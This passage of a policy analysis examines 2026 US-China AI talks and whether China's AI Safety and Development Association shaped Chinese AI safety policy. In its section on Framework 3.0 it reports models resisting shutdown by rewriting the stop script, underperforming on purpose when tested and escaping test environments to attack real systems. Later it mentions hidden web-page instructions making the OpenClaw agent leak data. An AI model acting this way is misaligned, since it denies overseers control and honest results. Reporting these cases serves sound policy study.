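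CnAISDA could have helped with the mismatch in Geneva if it had existed then. Its members employ people who test models for dangerous abilities, and those people could have answered the Americans' technical questions.

President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese announcement did not specify the topics of the dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts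 are cautiously optimistic*.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. During the delay, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the ChinaTalk newsletter that trust was low on both sides and that earlier efforts had turned into exchanges of grievances. He cited a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

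The first session took place on 20 September in New York, during trade negotiations that also covered tariffs and plans for a trade council. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke for the American side, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

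Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced a more formal arrangement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's new term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

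### Who speaks for China in these talks?

The official accounts name only one Chinese participant, He Lifeng. His role and the Commerce Ministry's briefing suggest that the trade negotiators run the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs when the first meeting under the new dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a spokesperson, told the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it.

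Neither government has named anyone from CnAISDA as a delegation member. The association's experts may still advise the negotiators privately, as Chinese scholars often do. The likely agenda resembles what Chinese scholars had proposed before the dialogue began, which suggests that their views carry some weight.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out the possible subjects in early October. It had spoken to people involved on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three areas for progress:

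- Agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
- Decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to do so.
- Place AI governance within wider exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a voice for other countries.

Xiao Qian had made a similar case on 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began. She is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying founded and which co-hosted the association's July meeting. Xiao thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and recommended narrow steps: technical exchanges on safety testing, crisis exercises, talks on common terms, and a way to communicate about AI incidents.

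Her proposals came before the government's, but this does not show that the association shaped the agenda. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, which does not belong to CnAISDA, published a similar list two days later. Cai's list also included incident reporting, testing methods and early warning, and she added that China would not accept rules defined by the United States alone. The ideas were circulating widely among Chinese foreign policy scholars, and American negotiators had their own reasons to want a warning channel.

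### Did the November meeting take place?

On 10 November Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

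The presidents met on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, presents this as one of the main results of the trip. As Bessent described it, this agreement goes beyond the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. He did not describe any exchange of testing methods.

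It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, with a photo caption that still described the next round as scheduled for November. Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government was known to have announced a separate session. Officials may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, or the dialogue may have been postponed again. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

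### Slowing down and setting limits

Prominent figures in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation of AI for weeks before the September agreement. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

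Guo addressed where countries should negotiate, but did not accept or reject a coordinated slowdown or name any ability that developers should avoid building. That fits a broader difference in outlook that CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described the same month. American debate focused on whether frontier AI could threaten humanity, while Chinese policymakers largely saw it as a powerful technology they could govern.

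Andrew Yao and Xue Lan both signed the 2025 Shanghai statement, which called for red lines that countries could verify.

Chinese officials could accept a red line more easily than a slowdown, because it would not require China to stop catching up with the United States. A red line would stop only work that led to a particular danger, such as a system that can escape human control. A slowdown would hold back every leading developer, including those whose systems were safe, and it could freeze the current ranking of countries. Chinese officials would still have to decide who checks compliance with a red line, and Guo's general support for the UN does not settle that.

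The difference affects how foreign governments should interpret the association. When Yao calls abroad for verifiable limits, he shows that a respected Chinese scientist can do so publicly, but this doesn't mean the government would agree to them.

### What is left for the association

Several Chinese bodies now deal with foreigners on AI, and the association has one of the narrower roles.

| Body | Main foreign contacts | Main subjects | Can it commit China? |
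|---|---|---|---|
| Trade delegation under He Lifeng | US Treasury and trade officials | AI risks and incidents, alongside trade | Yes, within what the leaders approve |
| Foreign Ministry | Other governments, the UN | China's general position, WAICO | Yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Governments at AI summits | Summit declarations | Yes, on the government's behalf |
| WAICO, with China as host | Its other member states | Access to AI, training, governance | No, China is one of 29 members |
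| World Internet Conference | Foreign experts and companies | Proposals on safety and open AI | No |
| CnAISDA | Safety researchers, embassy officials | Model testing, standards, frontier risks | No |

The association still handles technical discussions and informal contact with governments that do not want formal talks. The trade delegation has no reason to invite testing experts from Britain or Singapore. WAICO could cover testing in future, but it would be an awkward forum for governments that have not joined.

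The association is not the only Chinese host even for technical discussions of AI safety. During the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xue and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, spoke at Concordia AI's own safety forum. They appeared alongside Yoshua Bengio and Amandeep Singh Gill, a senior UN official for technology, and topics included open models and AI systems that improve themselves, according to Concordia AI. Foreign experts could therefore hear two of the association's leading figures in Shanghai that week without attending its event.

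CnAISDA's best chance of a larger role is in the talks with Washington. If the two governments exchange testing methods, the Chinese side will need people who run such tests, many of whom work at CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. The government could send them as a delegation from the association, whose name American officials already recognise as that of a counterpart to their own centre. It could as easily invite them through their employers, or choose specialists from the security organisations that work with Zhou on the national standards committee.

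## Has it given its experts influence over policy at home?

By late 2026, official Chinese texts were warning of dangers that Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi had described since 2023, including AI systems that escape human control. CnAISDA may have given these experts influence over policy. The warnings could also reflect the standing the experts had before the association existed, or pressures that would have led officials to the same position anyway.

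Four tests help to separate influence from attention.

| Test | What would meet it | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | An official text takes up something the experts proposed | A general call for "safe and controllable" AI |
| Role | One of the experts gains a part in deciding policy | An invitation to speak at a conference |
| Resources | The state gives them money, staff or legal powers | Permission to use a national name |
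| Restraint | The state accepts a limit it would otherwise refuse, such as compulsory tests for dangerous abilities | A limit that already served its own aims, such as a ban on political content |

Adoption is the easiest test to meet and restraint the hardest, because a government gives up little by adopting words, while restraint requires it to give something up.

A policy change can meet a test without the association having caused it. The case for its influence is stronger if the change came after its launch in February 2025, if officials credited the association or its members, and if people outside it were not asking for the same thing. Chinese scholars often advise in private, so a lack of public credit is only weak evidence that they had no influence.

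### The Politburo session of April 2025

Less than three months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. In the official summary, the leadership warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggested that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leaders' thinking and laying a foundation for regulation.

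The wording is some evidence of influence. The association's founding text asked for early warning (*yujing*) of AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and the Politburo later used the same word. But Chinese officials also use it for floods and epidemics, so it would probably appear in any plan for emergencies.

Senior officials were already discussing AI risk before the association existed. The Third Plenum called for a safety oversight system in 2024. At Davos, three weeks before the association's launch, Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver must trust before accelerating, according to Concordia AI. AI safety was also gaining attention in national security planning in early 2025. One essay from that period, summarised by Concordia AI, warned that AI could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power.

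The choice of Zheng Nanning to brief the Politburo does not suggest that the association had influence either. He comes from outside its membership and is not among its seven leading people, though he may have a looser tie to it, for instance through a shared committee.

The session only loosely meets the adoption test. Officials had already expressed concern, which explains the session better than the influence of a network that was a few weeks old.

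### Xi's speech in July 2026

Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended the conference. Safety was the second of his four main points. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "is always under human control", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026).

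Specialists noticed a change in how the speech treated AI safety. Commenting on it in DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) as a risk specific to AI. He had raised the same worry in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics. A leading safety researcher joked in Shanghai that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me", according to Paul Triolo's essay in the collection by Graylin and colleagues.

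The speech is the best evidence for the adoption test, because China's top leader publicly used the academic internationalists' vocabulary. His proposals were less new. Apart from laws, his list was the one the Politburo had used in April 2025. In the same passage he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. His specific promises were about access to AI.

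Xi may also have meant something different by "control" than the scholars did. Arcesati pointed out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology in Chinese AI policy. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay that treated human control broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. Arcesati found it unclear whether the leadership worried about alignment in the way foreign safety researchers do.

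Lu attributed the change to China's technical progress. When Chinese models were well behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. Now that Chinese models were close to the frontier, China needed to show foreign governments and customers that it shared their concerns. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, also expected stricter rules and more testing of models before release, but linked them to Xi's concern with stability. In another commentary that month, Schaefer described tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases as parts of a ten-year contest over whose AI the developing world will use.

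None of the five specialists mentioned CnAISDA, which is not surprising in short comments on a speech, but their explanations would hold even if the association had never existed. Its leading people could also have influenced the speech without it, since they had ways to reach the leadership before 2025. Xue advised the State Council, and Yao was known to Xi.

### Three versions of the safety framework

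Practical influence is more likely to show in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the CAC. Companies do not have to follow the framework, but TC260 uses it to plan standards, some of which become compulsory. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a draft standards plan followed the first version within four months, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025.

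The first version of the framework came out in September 2024, five months before the association's launch. Geopolitechs noted that it already listed the risks that AI could help people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and, in an extreme scenario, develop self-awareness beyond human control. The association therefore did not introduce these subjects, though some of its future members may have contributed to the framework.

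The second version, from September 2025, went further in several ways:

- The drafters warned that extremists and terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI, and recommended removing sensitive material from training data.
- They wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.
- They discussed the dangers of open models for the first time in an authoritative Chinese document, and warned that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones.

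The warning about open models does not suggest that Fu Ying, the association's spokesperson, had much influence on the text. She had defended open models against Yoshua Bengio in Paris seven months earlier, and the drafters now shared part of Bengio's concern. But they said only that the assessment of flaws spreading from such models "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

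The two researchers thought the framework was mainly for a Chinese audience. The CAC released it during its annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. The researchers credited the text to a coalition of technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies under the CAC, and did not mention CnAISDA.

At least one member publicly helped explain the new version. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote a commentary for the CAC's website saying that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. China Daily quoted him as calling this a "major leap". The regulator evidently trusted the laboratory to explain its policy, but Wang wrote as one of the laboratory's researchers. The CAC could also call on experts at non-member institutions. Hong Yanqing, a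 law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote a similar explanation and singled out the passages on extreme risk.

### Version 3.0 and the warnings of 2026

TC260 published the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported. In the preface, the drafters observed that AI had begun to speed up its own development by improving itself. They thought it necessary to watch whether the speed and direction of this progress might go beyond what humans can predict and control.

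TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also describes behaviour that developers had already reported. Some models had refused to shut down and had rewritten the script meant to stop them. Others had deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or had broken out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. The first version, two years earlier, had treated loss of control as an extreme scenario, but version 3.0 treats early signs of it as a current problem for testers.

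One of the opening principles is close to the association's founding text. The drafters called for active study of agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and the association had asked scientists and governments to reach a consensus on risks and red lines. The two texts match on an unusual subject, which meets the adoption test. But the drafters proposed only to study the norms, and the same principle makes AI development the "first priority".

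Much of the other wording on control seems to come from Xi. The drafters repeated his July list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and promised to seek answers to the four questions about AI he had asked in Shanghai. In their passage on international cooperation, they named the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform, but not CnAISDA.

The association's part in the drafting is also unclear. In the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 named two participants, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC. It mentioned research institutes and companies only as groups, which could easily include members of the association.

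The framework followed another warning that month. Four days before its release, Concordia AI headlined a newsletter with the news that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI-related biological risks. Two months earlier, at the association's July meeting, Yao had named "long-horizon loss of control" as one of three main risks. The timing is consistent with the association having influenced the regulator, but other government bodies had been warning about AI agents since the winter.

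They were reacting to OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. Concordia AI traced the official response. On 5 February, a vulnerability database under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that some versions carried high security risks. In March, the national internet emergency centre explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security issued its own guidance. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using the agent safely. Sixth Tone reported that by July, experts at the World AI Conference were focusing less on harmful content alone and more on autonomous agents.

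These warnings concerned leaks, malicious add-ons and misunderstood instructions, not human extinction. But an agent that misuses its access to a computer gives officials a familiar example of a system acting against its user's wishes, and a popular product probably did more than any conference to make regulators see the subject as urgent.

Members of the association also contributed to this work under their own names. CAICT helped find and fix a flaw in OpenClaw, and a team from Tsinghua and Ant Group proposed a way to secure it. The industry alliance that CAICT runs had already led a set of safety commitments for AI agents, which 13 companies signed in early February.

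### The standards group of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a working group for AI safety. Until then, a special group that also covered quantum computing had done most of the committee's AI safety work. Zhou Bowen chairs the new group and Wei Kai is a vice-chair, so two of its five leaders are also among the association's seven.

This is the clearest success on the role test, because the group drafts national standards, some of which shape what companies must do. For example, the pass mark in the compulsory chatbot assessment comes from a TC260 standard. Members of the group can decide how to test for a danger, but the CAC and other ministries still decide whether to require the test.

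The two men's jobs are enough to explain their appointments. Zhou's laboratory has China's most developed tests for catastrophic risks, and Wei's think tank has long written standards. The other three vice-chairs come from outside the association, so membership was not required. Concordia AI's list of the group's leaders gives their employers but does not mention CnAISDA.

The dates also suggest that ideas moved from TC260 to the association. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. On 4 April TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included a way to assess how mature a company's AI security is. Both subjects were on the association's agenda in July, and the association gave this work a foreign audience.

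The rest of the committee's list was more conventional:

- how to classify and grade the risks of AI applications
- the safety of AI services that behave like people
- the safety of agents
- guardrails
- the protection of data and personal information

The list has no separate item for loss of control or biological weapons, though work on agents could cover part of loss of control. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a similar balance in a 90-page TC260 report on agents. Its drafters identified 11 threats, mostly practical ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but they also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

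### CAICT's ranking of risks

The association has had limited success in persuading even one of its own members. On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in which it ranked risks by how severe and how likely they were, and how mature the technology was. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, explained the result:

- High priority: severe and likely dangers that current systems already pose.
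- Medium priority: data leaks from chatbots in some industries, which are likely but less severe.
- Medium-to-low priority: self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence, which would be extremely severe but are unlikely soon.
- Low priority: risks from uses that are still experimental, or that threaten little.

CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Its ranking makes sense if a government can wait for clear signs of danger before it acts. Yao and the other scientists who warn of catastrophe think it cannot wait, because people may be unable to correct a system once it is out of control. They would give a severe but unlikely danger a high priority if the preparations take years. So the two sides could agree that loss of control is unlikely soon and still disagree about when to start work on it.

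CAICT's main safety report of the year did not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This surprised Concordia AI, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about these dangers four months earlier in a speech at the association's plenary in Shanghai.

CAICT gave more attention to cyberattacks, for which it had evidence. In its tests of 15 coding models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. In 9.5 percent of outputs, the code needed no changes to cause real harm. This suggests measurements may persuade a ministry's think tank more than warnings from eminent scientists do.

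CAICT's position changed in February 2026, when it added a "frontier safety" category to its safety benchmark, covering deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields. It did not say what had changed since November. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics.

In January 2026 CAICT also published a report on governing AI safety in industry, which gives an idea of how it sees the association. The report mentioned CnAISDA in a passage on international cooperation, as the host of a side event at the 2025 World AI Conference. On policy within China, it cited the State Council, the ministries, the CAC and the standards bodies. CAICT credited itself, not the association, with leading the release of the July 2025 company commitments.

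### What regulators and developers still put first

China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and Sheehan and Singer did not expect this to change after the second framework. Other official texts from 2025 fit their view. The first national standards on AI security covered only current harms, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia AI found that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties. A general AI law, which could have required tests for dangerous abilities, was not an urgent part of the government's legislative plans.

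Alvin Wang Graylin found in July 2026 that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. They followed the government's rules, which they already found burdensome. Their plans largely left out loss of control over AI, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators equated safety with control of information.

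Several of his contacts partly blamed US export controls on chips. They argued that the controls left laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, and that developers short of resources were more likely to cut corners. Shortages do force choices, but companies that want the controls lifted also benefit from this argument. It also doesn't explain why the laboratories treated safety as something to do for regulators.

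Some developers have since taken further safety measures. Concordia AI's newsletter headlines from September and October 2026 mention a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and curbs on cyberattacks in connection with Kimi, Moonshot AI's model family. These measures and DeepSeek's November risk policy resemble what the association's experts recommend, but no source credits the association with any of them.

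The government accepted some limits on AI in 2026, though none is a good example of the restraint described in the fourth test. It banned AI partners for minors, which fits its long-standing concern about technology's influence on young people. By late October it had also introduced export controls on AI, though these did not mean the end of open models, according to Concordia AI's headline. Arcesati had asked in July whether discussion of such controls came from fear of dangerous models or fear of losing valuable technology. If it was mainly the second, the controls served China's existing aims and required little sacrifice.

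Requiring Chinese companies to test AI for dangerous abilities before release would be different, because it could slow them in a race that their government wants them to win. Schaefer expected more such testing after Xi's speech, but no rule requiring it was known by early December. In September the Foreign Ministry avoided a question about slowing AI development.

The association has done worst on resources, since it still has no announced budget, staff or legal powers.

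### The debate over causes

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues gave the most hopeful assessment. They saw CnAISDA's launch as a major victory for a small group that had long warned about catastrophic risk, and hoped its members would use their higher standing to press for change at home. They also saw the company safety commitments as proof that a foreign idea could gain acceptance in China.

The same researchers described the association's views as a minority position among policymakers focused on growth. They wrote that the question of whether it could turn its new standing into policy was "definitively unanswered". They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test, based on how seriously top leaders discussed frontier safety there and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang called for human control of AI at the conference, but the company commitments were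 voluntary and built on CAICT's earlier project.

They argued that ideas about AI safety spread between countries when those ideas complement national interests. Their theory implies, though they did not spell this out, that the Chinese government will adopt the experts' proposals mainly where it already has reasons to want them. If so, adoption alone cannot prove that the experts have influence. Only adoption of a limit that goes against the government's other interests could prove it.

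The newsletter Geopolitechs was more sceptical, writing in September 2025 that Chinese scholars were debating AI governance intensely but that much of this debate seemed to have limited influence on policy. In its view, the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules and preferred to work through TC260's annual framework. If that is right, scholars gain influence by joining TC260's drafting work, as Zhou and Wei later did.

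Scholars outside the association also made similar proposals. In early 2026, legal scholars at two institutions that do not belong to CnAISDA, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, called for rules on extreme AI risks. The Academy group wanted developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises that might follow from a loss of control. This overlap makes it hard to credit one network with the result.

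The best argument for the association is that its influence may not show until something goes wrong. Singer and colleagues thought that a major AI incident could quickly turn the government's attention from innovation to risk, especially if it began in a Chinese laboratory. Officials would then need people who already had tests, thresholds and foreign contacts. Zhou and Wei sit on the committee that would probably write the technical rules, and Yao has been warning about such an event for years. But officials would most likely call on them as heads of their own institutions, as they did in March 2026, rather than as members of the association.
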